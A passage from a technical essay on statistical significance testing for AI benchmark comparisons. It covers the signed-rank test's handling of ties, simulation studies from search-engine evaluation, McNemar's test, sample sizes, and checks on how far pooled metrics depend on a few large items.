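Pratt's method includes the zeros in the ranking but leaves their ranks out of both sums. In the original data, the zero takes rank 1, the positive values get ranks 2 to 12, and −18 gets rank 13. The p-value is 49/4,096, or 0.0120. Lowering the data raises the p-value to 0.0133, as it should.

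The choice can matter much more on a benchmark with many ties. Suppose models A and B tie on 900 of 1,000 items. Of the other 100, A loses 60 by 0.001 to 0.060 and wins 40 by 0.61 to 1.00. If the analyst drops the zeros, the test favours A with p = 0.017. With Pratt's method, it leans toward B with p = 0.08.

The reversal happens because the 900 zeros take the lowest ranks. The remaining differences get ranks from 901 to 1,000, which are nearly equal, so the test becomes almost a count of wins. Each of A's few large wins then counts for little more than each of B's small ones.

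*On methods of handling ties in the Wilcoxon signed-rank test* (1973) compared the efficiency of the two approaches and found that each is better in some situations. GraphPad, maker of the statistics program Prism, says that users can't know which situation they are in, and that one zero among 200 pairs hardly matters. The Minnesota notes accept dropping zeros in this test but say that ignoring data in favour of the null hypothesis "still seems like cheating".

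Pratt's method seems the better default for a claim about a whole benchmark. Its rank sums count the positive and negative Walsh averages over all the items, whereas dropping zeros restricts the comparison to items on which the models differ. The mean difference doesn't require this choice, because a tie contributes zero to it.

Software defaults differ, so a report should name the method it used:

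- SciPy drops zeros unless the user chooses another option. With 50 or fewer differences, it calculates exact p-values if there are no ties or zeros. If there are any, it goes through every sign pattern only for up to 13 differences and otherwise uses the normal approximation.
- R calculates exact p-values by default for fewer than 50 values, even with ties. Since version 4.6.0, those exact calculations have kept zeros, as Pratt recommended. The normal approximation will keep them only from version 4.7.0, so in 4.6.0 the treatment of zeros changes with the size of the benchmark.
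- SAS's *Modifications of the Wilcoxon signed rank test and exact p-values* (2023) explains that the standard SAS procedure drops zeros and calculates exact p-values for up to 20 nonzero differences. Pratt's method requires a separate program.
- JMP's *Wilcoxon Signed Rank Test* (2021) describes Pratt's adjustment as the program's treatment of zeros, and Prism has let users choose either method since version 6.

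### All-or-nothing scores

If every answer scores 0 or 1, the paired differences can only be −1, 0 or +1. All the nonzero differences have the same size and get the same rank, so the test reduces to a sign test on the items where the models differ:

z = (items only A solved − items only B solved) / √(items only one model solved)

When items are scored right or wrong, dropping zeros and Pratt's method give the same result, because all nonzero differences share one rank, which cancels out. The signed-rank test also no longer conflicts with the average, because the differences are symmetric about zero exactly when the two models have equal true accuracy. The signed-rank test and the t-test therefore have the same null hypothesis.

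Suppose, for example, that A alone solves 15 of 100 questions, B alone solves 5, and the models tie on the other 80. The formula gives z = 2.24 and p = 0.025. The t-test also gives p = 0.025, while the exact sign test gives p = 0.041. SciPy's default would report 0.025, since it switches to the normal approximation when there are this many ties.

The Hodges–Lehmann estimate is uninformative here. Of the 5,050 Walsh averages, 3,240 come from pairs of tied items and equal 0, so the median is 0 even though the test is significant. The difference in accuracy, 10 percentage points, is a much better effect size. For right-or-wrong scores, an analyst can count the items that only one model solved and run an exact sign test.

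### The case for ranks

When the differences are symmetric, ranks can detect the same advantage with far fewer items. Statisticians measure this with the asymptotic relative efficiency, which on large benchmarks is approximately the number of items the t-test needs for each item the signed-rank test needs. If A's advantage shifts every difference by the same small amount, it is

12σ² × (∫ f(x)² dx)²

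where σ is the standard deviation of the differences and f is their probability density. For normal differences, this equals 3/π, or 0.955, as *Error-free milestones* reports. Using ranks on normal data therefore costs less than 5% of the items. For the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the efficiency is 1.5.

The gain can be much larger when most differences are small and a few are large, as is common in benchmarks. If 90% of the differences are spread evenly between −0.05 and +0.05 and the rest evenly between −1 and +1, the formula gives about 27. The few large differences account for most of the standard error of the mean but hardly affect the ranks.

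That figure depends on A having the same small advantage on every item, which is unlikely when scores are capped at 1 and many items are tied. Suppose instead that each model wins 45 items by a small margin and A wins another 10 by 0.9. The t statistic is 3.3 (p = 0.001), while the signed-rank test typically gives z = 1.6 (p = 0.10). The evidence for A comes from the 10 large differences, and the signed-rank test discards most of it by replacing their sizes with ranks.

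The stronger argument for ranks is that they protect against extreme values that shouldn't count, such as those caused by grading errors. An example in R's manual uses the whole numbers from −2 to 11 and a fifteenth value of 1,000. If the fifteenth value were 12, the mean would be 5 and t would be 4.3. With 1,000, the mean is 71, but t falls to 1.1 because the standard error grows by a larger factor than the mean. The signed ranks are the same in both cases, and the median of the Walsh averages stays at 5.

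The Minnesota notes put the breakdown point of the signed-rank procedures at 0.293. This is the share of the data that must be corrupted before the estimate can become arbitrarily wrong. The mean has a breakdown point of 0 and the median 0.5. Robustness to corrupted data matters less when scores are bounded. If scores lie between 0 and 1, one wrong score on a 100-item benchmark can change the mean difference by at most 0.01. If the extreme scores are correct, reducing their influence can hide the failures that matter most to users.

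### The case against ranks

The main objection is that analysts usually report average scores and then test something else. Smucker and colleagues argue that a test should use the statistic the researcher reports. A leaderboard that ranks models by their averages should therefore use a test of the mean difference. Otherwise, a reader could see A's higher average beside a significant p-value, as in the 100-item example, and conclude that the test favours A when it favours B.

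Smucker and colleagues also measured how much this choice matters. Across 11,986 pairs of TREC systems that were not obviously different, p-values from the t-test typically differed from those of the sign-flip test of the mean by 0.007, while p-values from the signed-rank test differed by 0.153. They count the resulting disagreements about significance as "misses" and "false alarms" by the signed-rank test. These labels are fair for researchers who want to compare averages, but they don't show that the test is wrong about ranks.

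Urbano goes further and recommends abandoning the test in search-engine evaluation, where the question is whether systems perform equally well on average. The same argument applies to AI benchmarks that report averages, especially when one model has fewer but larger wins than the other. An analyst with a reason to compare models by ranks can still use the test, but should report the Hodges–Lehmann estimate alongside the mean difference so that readers can see when the two have opposite signs.

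## How the tests perform when the truth is known

In theory, the t-test is less reliable when differences are skewed, the bootstrap when the benchmark is small, and the signed-rank test when differences are asymmetric. How much these problems matter in practice depends on how real score differences are distributed. To measure how often a test is wrong, researchers need data for which they already know whether the two systems differ.

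Search-engine researchers have studied this the longest, and their scores resemble graded AI benchmark scores. In a typical evaluation, each system looks for documents on 50 topics, which are the items, and human assessors decide which documents are relevant. A common score for each topic is average precision. The evaluator goes down the system's ranked list and, at each relevant document, calculates the share of documents up to and including that one that are relevant. The score is the average of these shares, counting zero for each relevant document the system missed. It runs from 0 to 1, usually with many low values and a few high ones.

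### Agreement on real scores

Smucker and colleagues ran five tests on 18,820 pairs of systems from five TREC evaluations. The table repeats the p-values for the example pair from the previous section and adds the bootstrap's. The last column shows how far each test's p-values typically were from the permutation test's, for pairs of systems that were not obviously different.

| Test | p-value for the example pair | Typical distance from the permutation test |
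|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.014 | – |
| t | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Bootstrap (shifted differences) | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Signed-rank | 0.056 | 0.153 |
| Sign | 0.32 | 0.256 |

The permutation test, the t-test and the bootstrap gave nearly the same p-values. When at least one of the three gave a p-value between 0.01 and 0.1, they differed from each other by about 0.006, while the signed-rank test differed from them by about 0.06. A pair with a p-value of 0.03 on the t-test could easily have a p-value of 0.09 on the signed-rank test. The bootstrap's p-values were slightly but consistently smaller than the others', and adding 0.005 to each bootstrap p-value improved the agreement.

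Agreement between tests doesn't show which one is right. Parapar, Losada and colleagues (2019), in *Using Score Distributions to Compare Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, object to judging the signed-rank and sign tests against the permutation test. When two systems are equal, the permutation test still reports a difference 5% of the time, and a test that correctly reports no difference in those cases is then counted as having missed one.

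Cormack and Lynam (2007), in *Validity and Power of t-Test for Comparing MAP and GMAP*, checked the tests against fresh topics instead. They took 110 systems with scores on 249 topics and repeatedly drew two separate sets of 124 topics. They used the p-value for two systems on one set to calculate the probability that the other set would put those systems in the opposite order. This probability is larger than the p-value because the second set also has sampling error. If the p-values are accurate, the predicted number of reversals should match the actual number.

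The t-test came close to predicting the correct number of reversals. Among 1,688 comparisons with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.02, it predicted 101 reversals and 98 occurred. Over all 47,080 comparisons, it predicted about 3,550 and 3,440 occurred.

| Test | Typical error in predicted reversals | Differences detected at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| t | 8.6% | 77.8% |
| Signed-rank | 13.8% | 80.1% |
| Sign | 16.4% | 75.7% |

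Cormack and Lynam conclude that the t-test is the best choice overall, but their evidence is modest. Even with perfect p-values, chance variation in the number of reversals would produce an error of about 6% or more. The t-test's p-values were therefore about as accurate as this method can show, and the signed-rank test's disadvantage is small. Splitting the topics also can't reveal an error that affects both sets in the same way.

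### Simulated scores on new topics

To count errors directly, Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic simulated scores with known true averages in *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*. For each simulation, they:

1. chose two real systems and fitted a distribution to each one's scores;
2. fitted a model of how the two systems' scores vary together, since topics that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other;
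3. gave both systems the same distribution but kept this dependence, so that their true averages were equal;
4. drew scores for 25, 50 or 100 new topics and ran five tests on them.

They repeated this about 1.7 million times for each number of topics and each of five kinds of score. Together with simulations of systems that did differ, this produced more than 500 million p-values. With 50 topics, the two-sided false-positive rates were:

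| Test | Cutoff of 0.05 | Cutoff of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| t | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Permutation | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Bootstrap (shifted differences) | 5.9% | 1.4% |

The bootstrap's excess is almost exactly what we would expect from its intervals being too narrow on small samples. With 50 normally distributed differences, this narrowness alone would give rates of 5.8% and 1.4%, so skewness added almost nothing to the two-sided rate. The excess also shrank as the number of topics grew.

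The signed-rank test also produced too many false positives, but its excess grew with the number of topics. Step 3 makes the averages equal without making the differences symmetric. In an extreme case, B's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and A scores 0.1 lower than B on the 90% of topics where B scores at least 0.1, and 0.9 higher than B on the other 10%. Both systems then have exactly the same distribution of scores, but the differences between them are not symmetric around zero.

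Much milder asymmetry is enough to cause trouble on a large benchmark. Suppose the true averages are equal, but the combined difference on two random items favours A 55% of the time. The signed-rank test's z then centres on about 0.05 × √(3n) instead of 0, which gives roughly these false-positive rates:

| Items | Rate at which the test reports a difference |
|---|---|
| 25 | 7% |
| 50 | 9% |
| 100 | 14% |
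| 1,000 | 78% |

The signed-rank test did better on precision at 10, the share of a system's top ten documents that are relevant. Urbano and colleagues note that differences on this score are very symmetric in practice.

When the true averages differed by 0.01 to 0.1, every test except the sign test had similar power. The bootstrap usually had the most, and the signed-rank test had slightly more than the t-test on some scores. The bootstrap and signed-rank tests also gave more false positives, so part of their advantage is what any test would gain from a looser cutoff.

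The study also measured how often a significant result favoured the worse system. With average precision, 50 topics and a true gap of 0.01, the t-test found a significant difference 9.5% of the time, and about one in 14 of those results favoured the worse system. The signed-rank and sign tests made this mistake more often.

These results may overstate how well the t-test performs on very lopsided data. When two systems have the same distribution of scores and similar strengths, the differences between their scores are usually fairly balanced, so the simulations rarely include cases where one system wins a few items by a huge margin but the averages are equal. The skewness formula is still the better guide for such data.

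### Simulated reruns on the same topics

Parapar and colleagues reached the opposite recommendation with a different simulation. They modelled the distribution of the numbers that 268 real search systems used to rank documents on each topic, separately for relevant and non-relevant documents. To compare two equal systems, they drew two ranked lists per topic from the same model, calculated the average precision of each and ran the tests. They did this 1,000 times per system. To create a better system, they raised the typical number for relevant documents by up to 30%, which moves those documents up the list.

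The signed-rank and permutation tests had false-positive rates close to 5%, while the t-test, the sign test and the bootstrap had rates below 5%. The signed-rank and sign tests had the most power, and Parapar and colleagues recommend using either one.

The two studies conflict because they simulate different things:

| | Urbano and colleagues | Parapar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The topics | The systems' output on fixed topics |
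| Null hypothesis | The two true averages are equal | The two systems are the same on every topic |
| Differences under the null hypothesis | Can be asymmetric | Always symmetric |
| A real improvement | Raises the average over all topics | Moves relevant documents up on every topic |

When the same model produces both outputs, the signed-rank test's null hypothesis is true by design, so its correct error rate is no surprise.

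The simulated improvement also favors the signed-rank test, because it shifts the scores on every topic in the same direction. Random variation between runs probably differs a lot from topic to topic, which reduces the t-test's power. Suppose the standard deviation of this variation is 0.01 on half the topics and 0.1 on the other half, and one system has the same tiny advantage on all of them. The t-test would then need almost six times as many topics as the signed-rank test to reach the same power, and almost ten times as many as the sign test, because the noisy topics dominate the standard error of the mean.

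Uneven noise may also explain why the bootstrap had too many false positives in one study and too few in the other. If one difference is much larger than the rest, a resample can contain it twice or not at all, so large resampled means are common and the p-value is high. This happened in the earlier example with four differences of 0 and one of 1.

Which study is more relevant depends on the comparison. A developer who wants to know whether a faster version of a model behaves differently at all on a fixed set of items is asking a question like the one Parapar and colleagues studied. A leaderboard compares different models, each with its own strengths, and readers want to know which would have the higher average on new items. The simulation by Urbano and colleagues is the better guide to that question, as they argue.

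Search researchers still disagree about which test to use. *Testing the Tests*, which introduces another simulation method, calls the choice "still controversial". Otero et al. (2025) favour the signed-rank test again, this time for comparing several systems at once.

### Simulated AI benchmarks

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports the most extensive simulations of AI evaluation scores. Arawjo used them to set the defaults of evalstats, a Python package that chooses an interval and a test for the user. The simulated benchmarks are small, mostly 15 to 100 items, with right-or-wrong scores, continuous scores from 0 to 1, or ratings from 1 to 5. The continuous scores follow 14 distributions, including some with scores piled up at both ends, extreme skew, or 70% zeros. Arawjo also varied how closely scores on the same item agreed, and ran 300 trials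 for each combination of settings.

For continuous scores, the simulations gave these results:

| Test | False positives, 20 items | 50 items | 100 items | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 4.9% | 4.8% | 5.2% | 54% |
| Signed-rank | 4.8% | 5.0% | 5.1% | 54% |
| Permutation | 5.0% | 4.9% | 5.1% | 54% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 7.0% | 5.6% | 5.5% | 58% |
| Bayesian bootstrap | 7.4% | 5.8% | 5.6% | 59% |
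| Sign | 2.8% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 44% |

The Bayesian bootstrap gives the items random weights instead of drawing them with replacement. On small benchmarks, both it and the percentile bootstrap give too many false positives, about as many as expected from how narrow their intervals are. The smooth bootstrap, which adds a little random noise to the resampled scores, is too conservative, with an average false-positive rate of 4.0%.

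In the worst combination, the t-test and the signed-rank test both had a false-positive rate of 9.7%. But with 300 trials per combination, the worst of several hundred combinations would have a rate of about 9% by chance even if every true rate were 5%.

Arawjo also drew small samples from the results of real models on real benchmarks. On continuous scores, the false-positive rate was 4.7% for the t-test and 4.6% for the signed-rank test, and the t-test had slightly more power (73% compared with 70%). To create a true null hypothesis, Arawjo randomly swapped the two models' scores on each item. This makes the differences symmetric about zero, which meets the signed-rank test's assumption and removes the skewness that would make the t-test less accurate.

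The experiment therefore shows that both tests work when two models are interchangeable. It doesn't contradict the finding by Urbano and colleagues that the signed-rank test goes wrong when averages are equal but differences are asymmetric. Subtracting the mean difference from every item instead would preserve the asymmetry of the real data, but some of the resulting scores would be impossible.

For p-values on numeric scores, Arawjo recommends the signed-rank test because it is slightly more cautious on very small benchmarks, makes no parametric assumptions and is widely known. But the t-test seems the better default for a tool that reports averages. By default, evalstats gives an interval for the mean difference alongside the signed-rank p-value, so on data like the 100-item example in the previous section, the interval would favour A while the p-value would be evidence for B. Arawjo rejected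 the signed-rank test for right-or-wrong scores partly because it disagreed more often with the accompanying interval, and the same argument applies to graded scores.

The simulations of confidence intervals point the same way. For the mean difference between two models on continuous scores, the 95% intervals had this coverage:

| Interval | 15 items | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 94.9% | 95.1% | 95.0% |
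| Log-odds t | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.0% |
| Studentized bootstrap | 94.2% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 91.7% | 94.2% | 94.5% |
| BCa bootstrap | 91.1% | 94.0% | 94.5% |
| Smooth bootstrap | 95.3% | 96.3% | 96.2% |

The log-odds t interval, Arawjo's choice for continuous scores, calculates its limits on a transformed scale so that they can't fall outside the possible range. BCa performs no better than the percentile method here, even though it corrects for skewness.

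For a single model's average, the ordinary t interval covered the true value only 87.9% of the time with 15 items and 94.0% with 100. It did much better for differences between two models' scores because these were less skewed. Differences between real models may be more skewed, since the two models' scores can have differently shaped distributions.

Coverage was also well below average in some combinations of settings. For continuous differences, the t interval's worst coverage was 86.7%, which is too low to be chance. For ratings from 1 to 5, its worst coverage was 74.0%, compared with 89.0% for the log-odds version. The simulations did not include Gaffke's interval, so they don't show how much wider it would be than these alternatives on typical AI scores.

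All these error rates assume that the scores measure what the analyst cares about. In an example from Arawjo, trained raters gave student essays on four subjects about equal scores (p = 0.47). The average scores from six AI judges agreed fairly well with the human scores, but a standard rank test on the AI averages gave p = 0.0002 because the judges overrated the essays on one subject and slightly underrated those on another. A correction based on 30 human-scored essays per subject raised the p-value to 0.31. An AI judge that favours one model's style could create a false difference between models in the same way, and changing the significance test would not fix it.

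### McNemar's test for right-or-wrong scores

When answers are simply right or wrong, the standard paired test is McNemar's, published in 1947. For such scores, the signed-rank test reduces to the usual large-sample version of McNemar's test. The exact version is the exact sign test on the items that only one model solved. It is conservative, with a false-positive rate usually below 5%, because the number of wins must be a whole number. The mid-p version compensates by counting only half the probability of the observed result. A continuity-corrected version uses the large-sample formula but first subtracts 1 from the size of the difference in wins.

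Kotawala compared the versions on simulated benchmarks of 500 items, with true differences chosen so that the power should be 80%. The table shows the results, along with each version's p-value for the earlier example in which A alone solved 15 questions and B alone solved 5:

| Version | p-value for 15 against 5 | Median power with 500 items |
|---|---|---|
| Large-sample | 0.025 | 79% |
| Mid-p | 0.027 | 79% |
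| Exact | 0.041 | 76% |
| Continuity-corrected | 0.044 | 76% |

All four had false-positive rates within 1.1 percentage points of 5%. So did the percentile bootstrap, which also had 79% power.

The choice of test matters more on small benchmarks. The exact test needs at least six items favouring one model to give a p-value below 0.05, whereas the mid-p version needs only five. In Arawjo's simulations, the exact test had an average false-positive rate of 1.0% and power of 28%, compared with 1.9% and 33% for mid-p. The paired t-test had a rate of 2.8% and power of 37%, so it is also a reasonable choice for right-or-wrong scores, though Arawjo recommends mid-p.

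Even on a large benchmark, the large-sample and exact versions of the test can disagree near the cutoff. For Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on HellaSwag, Kotawala's p-value of 0.049 comes from the large-sample version, while the exact version gives 0.054, so the result is borderline either way. These p-values imply that the two models' scores differed on only about 550 of the 10,042 items, with one model ahead by a net 46 items.

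For a confidence interval, Arawjo recommends a method that Douglas Bonett and Robert Price published in 2012. If A alone solved b of the n items and B alone solved c, the method adds one imaginary item to each model's wins:

p(A) = (b + 1)/(n + 2), p(B) = (c + 1)/(n + 2)

interval = p(A) − p(B) ± 1.96 × √( (p(A) + p(B) − (p(A) − p(B))²) / (n + 2) )

For the example with 15 and 5 wins out of 100, the interval runs from 0.010 to 0.186. If the models tie on all 100 items, it is ±0.027, whereas the t and bootstrap intervals shrink to zero width. Its coverage in the simulations was 99.2% with 15 items and 96.7% with 100, and it was at least 91.7% in every combination of settings. The Bayesian interval of Bowyer and colleagues had a slightly lower minimum coverage of 89.0%.

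The percentile bootstrap did far worse, with coverage of 62.9% for 15 items and 88.6% for 100. Those averages include deliberately lopsided cases, such as two models that both solve 90% of the items while only one solves any of the rest. On samples from real benchmarks, its coverage was 83.0% with 15 items and 95.5% with 100, so low coverage on real benchmarks is mainly a problem with a few dozen items or fewer.

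### How many items close comparisons need

Kotawala also asked whether public leaderboards have enough items to support their rankings. For right-or-wrong scores, the earlier formula for 80% power becomes

n = 7.85 × (share of items that only one model solves − d²) / d²

where d is the true difference in accuracy. If one model solves 65% of items, the other solves 60%, and their scores have a correlation of 0.30, the models disagree on 33% of items and the formula gives 1,028.

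An analyst using standard software can easily calculate half the number of items needed. Many calculators assume separate items for each model and give the number needed per model. Multiplying that number by 1 − r, where r is the correlation, to adjust for pairing gives 515 items in this example. This is too few because it allows for the variation in only one model's scores, and the analyst would have only about a 50% chance of detecting the difference.

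Kotawala applied the correct formula to 40 pairs of models on four benchmarks, treating each observed gap as the true one:

| Gap in accuracy | Pairs | Pairs with too few items for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 percentage points | 7 | 7 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
| More than 5 points | 23 | 0 |

To check the formula, Kotawala picked three pairs with gaps of 6 to 10 points and repeatedly drew samples of the recommended size from the real results. McNemar's test detected the difference in 79.6% to 82.7% of samples. The formula is therefore accurate when the gap is known, but its estimate is rough when the gap is small, because the observed gap could easily be much larger or smaller than the true one.

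### Few, moderate and many items

With 10 to 30 items, tests of the mean begin to disagree. Smucker, Allan and Carterette (2009), in *Agreement Among Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, repeated their comparison on smaller sets of topics:

| Topics | Typical gap between t and permutation p-values | Typical gap between bootstrap and permutation p-values |
|---|---|---|
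| 50 | 0.007 | 0.011 |
| 30 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| 20 | 0.018 | 0.026 |
| 10 | 0.037 | 0.051 |

The bootstrap's p-values were consistently smaller than the t-test's, and the gap grew with fewer topics. Together with the simulations, this is strong evidence against using the percentile bootstrap on small benchmarks. The t-test performs better, but Parapar and colleagues found that every test missed many real differences with fewer than 30 topics. The evalstats package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. In Cormack and Lynam's data, the t-test detected 56% of differences with 25 topics, 66% with 50 and 84% with 249. Many of those systems differed widely, so the rates would be lower for two similar models.

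With 50 to 100 items, the t-test and the permutation test give nearly the same answer, and the percentile bootstrap's false-positive rate is usually within about one percentage point of theirs. At this sample size, whether to compare averages or ranks matters much more than which test of the average to use.

With several hundred items or more, the bootstrap is about as accurate as the t-test unless the differences are very skewed. The signed-rank test also remains reliable when the differences are symmetric. When the differences are asymmetric, adding items makes a significant result more likely even if the two models have equal averages. Analysts comparing averages therefore have more reason to avoid the signed-rank test with 1,000 items than with 20.

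## Pooled metrics and results driven by a few large items

Averages usually give every item equal weight. Some benchmarks instead add up dollars, tokens or passed checks over all items, which gives larger items more weight. A single item can then determine which model leads, and the result may depend on far fewer items than the benchmark contains.

### Ratios of totals

An equal-weight or "macro" average is the sum of the item scores divided by the number of items. A pooled or "micro" average divides one total by another:

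pooled score = sum of (size × score) / sum of sizes

An item's size is its number of units, such as the number of checks it contains or its price in dollars. If a model passes 9 of 10 checks on one item and 20 of 100 on another, its equal-weight average is 0.55 and its pooled score is 29/110, or about 0.26.

For two models, the pooled difference and the mean difference are linked by

pooled difference = mean difference + (covariance of size and paired difference) / (average size)

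The pooled difference and the mean per-item difference agree when the paired differences are unrelated to item size. They can have opposite signs when one model does better on the large items and the other does better on the small ones.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, use both kinds of average. Their benchmark consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge an AI agent's work at least as good as the professional's. "Dollars earned" adds up what the professionals charged for those projects, and dividing it by the total of $143,991 gives a pooled score. The percentages imply that the best agents completed only four to six projects each:

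| Agent | Automation rate | Projects completed | Dollars earned | Share of all dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 5 | $858 | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 | $1,180 | 0.8% |

GPT-5 completed one project fewer than Grok 4 but earned more. Such reversals happen easily because project prices vary so much. The median project cost $200, the mean was about $633, and the most expensive cost more than $10,000. That one project accounts for 0.4% of the automation rate but at least 7% of the total dollar value, and completing it would have earned an agent nearly six times Manus's total. Agents have improved since then, and *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reports an automation rate of 16.1% for Fable 5. When an agent completes more projects, its earnings depend less on any one of them, but the most expensive project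 still accounts for at least 7% of the total dollar value.

Mazeika and colleagues also report "autoflation", the percentage by which the total cost of the projects falls if a client uses the cheapest acceptable deliverable for each one. This is another ratio of totals. Because one wrongly accepted deliverable can change it, they audit every AI deliverable that evaluators marked as successful.

Other evaluations total different units. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) adds up the predicted prices of the synthetic programming and data-analysis tasks that a model solves. Perplexity, a common measure of how well a language model predicts text, pools tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) calculate it from the total log-probability of all documents divided by their total number of tokens,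 so a long document counts for more than a short one. A benchmark that totalled working time would also weight items unevenly. Projects in the Remote Labor Index took professionals a median of 11.5 hours but a mean of 28.9.

### One item with half the units

Suppose a benchmark has one item with 1,000 units and 99 items with 10 units each:

| | Units | A's score | B's score | Difference | A's lead in units |
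|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large item | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.4 | +400 |
| Each small item | 10 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −1 |
| Pooled | 1,990 | 0.701 | 0.550 | +0.151 | +301 |
| Equally weighted | – | 0.504 | 0.599 | −0.095 | – |

A leads the pooled score by 15 points, and B leads the equal-weight average by almost 10.

To bootstrap the pooled difference, the analyst draws 100 items with replacement and recalculates both totals each time. The probability that a resample contains no copy of the large item is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The result depends only on how many copies it contains:

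| Copies of the large item | Pooled difference | Probability | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.100 | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| 1 | +0.151 | 37.0% | 73.6% |
| 2 | +0.236 | 18.5% | 92.1% |
| 3 | +0.278 | 6.1% | 98.2% |
| 4 or more | above +0.30 | 1.8% | 100% |

The 95% percentile interval therefore runs from −0.10 to 0.28. No resample gives a value between −0.10 and 0.15, so a histogram of the resamples would show separate clusters, but the interval alone looks like an ordinary wide one.

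The interval should include zero. If large items make up 1% of the population, 37% of new 100-item benchmarks would contain none of them, and B would lead on the pooled score too. But the percentile limits are not reliable 95% limits, because the sample's single large item isn't enough to estimate how much the models' scores vary on such items.

A quick warning sign is the effective number of items:

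effective number = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

With the sizes as weights, this is 1,990² / (1,000² + 99 × 10²), or 3.9. If the paired differences are independent and have the same variance, the pooled difference is about as uncertain as an ordinary average of four items, and its standard error is about five times that of the equal-weight average of all 100. The equal-variance assumption is rough, since a score based on 1,000 units may be less noisy than one based on 10. But a value of 3.9 on a benchmark of 100 items is a clear sign that the number of items overstates the evidence.

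The comparison is much more conclusive when items are weighted equally. The t interval for the mean difference is −0.105 to −0.085, although this is too narrow because the differences are extremely skewed. Gaffke's interval is −0.13 to −0.05, which also excludes zero. B is therefore better per item, but the benchmark results are not enough to tell which model would be better per unit.

### Checking how much rests on a few items

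The first check is to report both the pooled and equal-weight differences. If they have opposite signs, as here, which model scores higher depends on how heavily the large items are weighted. Even if the signs match, the result can depend on a few items whose differences are large enough to dominate the equal-weight average.

The analyst should next calculate each item's share of the total difference:

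share = (size × paired difference) / (sum of size × paired difference over all items)

For an equal-weight average, every size is 1. In the example, the large item's share of A's pooled lead is 400/301, or 133%, and the other 99 items together contribute −33%. A share can exceed 100% because items that favour B cancel part of A's lead. When the net difference is close to zero, the shares become very large, so it helps to list the contributions in units as well.

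In leave-one-out recomputation, the analyst removes each item in turn and recalculates the difference from the rest to see whether any single item changes the conclusion. Removing the large item lowers the pooled difference from +0.151 to −0.100, while removing any one small item raises it slightly to +0.153. The equal-weight difference stays between −0.100 and −0.095 whichever item is removed.

Leave-one-out can miss items that change the result only when removed together. Suppose the benchmark had two large items like the one above and 98 small ones. A would lead by 702 units with all items included and by 302 with either large item removed, so every leave-one-out result would favour A. With both large items removed, B would lead by 98.

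The fourth check therefore removes the k items that most favour the leader, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For the sign of a pooled or equal-weight difference, this needs no search. The analyst sorts the items by size × paired difference and removes them from the top until the remaining sum changes sign. No smaller set can reverse the result. The number varies widely between the examples used so far:

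| Comparison | Leader | Items to remove before the other model leads |
|---|---|---|
| Large-item example, pooled | A | 1 of 100 |
| Large-item example, equally weighted | B | 96 of 100 |
| Signed-rank example with 20 large wins and 80 small losses, equally weighted | A | 17 of 100 |

A's lead in the signed-rank example comes from large wins, but it doesn't hang on two or three of them.

The last check uses an average that limits the influence of extreme values. A trimmed mean sorts the paired differences, discards the same share from each end and averages the rest. A capped mean keeps every item but limits its size or difference to some maximum. If the analyst caps item sizes at 100 units in the large-item example, the pooled difference becomes −0.054. A leads only if the large item counts for at least 248 units, so readers can judge whether it should count as much as 25 ordinary items.

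Trimming and capping are useful checks on the main result but poor replacements for it. When the differences are asymmetric, a trimmed mean estimates a different centre from the ordinary mean. Ranks have a similar effect because they don't reflect how extreme the largest differences are. In the signed-rank example, trimming 18% from each end instead of 17% changes the leader from A to B. Analysts should therefore fix the amount of trimming before seeing the results, and repeat the trimming within every bootstrap resample.

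### The Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation

Sorting by contribution works for the sign of an average. It doesn't work directly for scores from a fitted model. It also doesn't work directly for statistical significance, because removing an item changes the standard error too. Trying every subset is impossible in practice. There are more than a billion ways to remove four observations from a dataset of 400, and checking them all at one second per analysis would take over 33 years.

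Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, developed an approximation that needs little more than the original analysis. Its name, the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation (AMIP), refers to the largest change that removing a given share of the data can cause. The procedure is:

1. Express the conclusion as a number that is positive while the conclusion holds. For "A leads", this is the difference itself. For "A leads significantly", it is the difference minus 1.96 standard errors.
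2. Attach a factor of 1 to each item. Changing a factor to 0 removes that item.
3. Calculate each item's influence score, the rate at which the number changes as the item's factor changes from 1.
4. Sort the items from the most positive score, which supports the conclusion most, to the most negative.
5. Add up the scores from the top until their sum exceeds the number from step 1. The items counted so far are the smallest set that the approximation expects to overturn the conclusion.
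6. Remove those items and run the full analysis again.

For a mean difference m over n items, the influence score of an item with difference d is (d − m)/n. For a pooled difference D, it is

size × (d − D) / (sum of sizes)

Step 6 matters because the first five steps assume that the effect of removing items is linear. If the conclusion changes in the new analysis, that proves it depends on the removed items. Otherwise, removing a different set might still overturn it.

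The large-item example shows how the straight-line approximation can fail. Removing the large item changes the difference from 0.151 to −0.100, which puts B ahead. The item's influence score is 0.125, so the approximation predicts that A would still lead by 0.026. All the other items have negative scores, so removing them would only raise A's predicted lead, and the method would wrongly indicate that no removal can put B ahead. The approximation is meant for removing items that hold only a small part of the data, and this item holds half the units.

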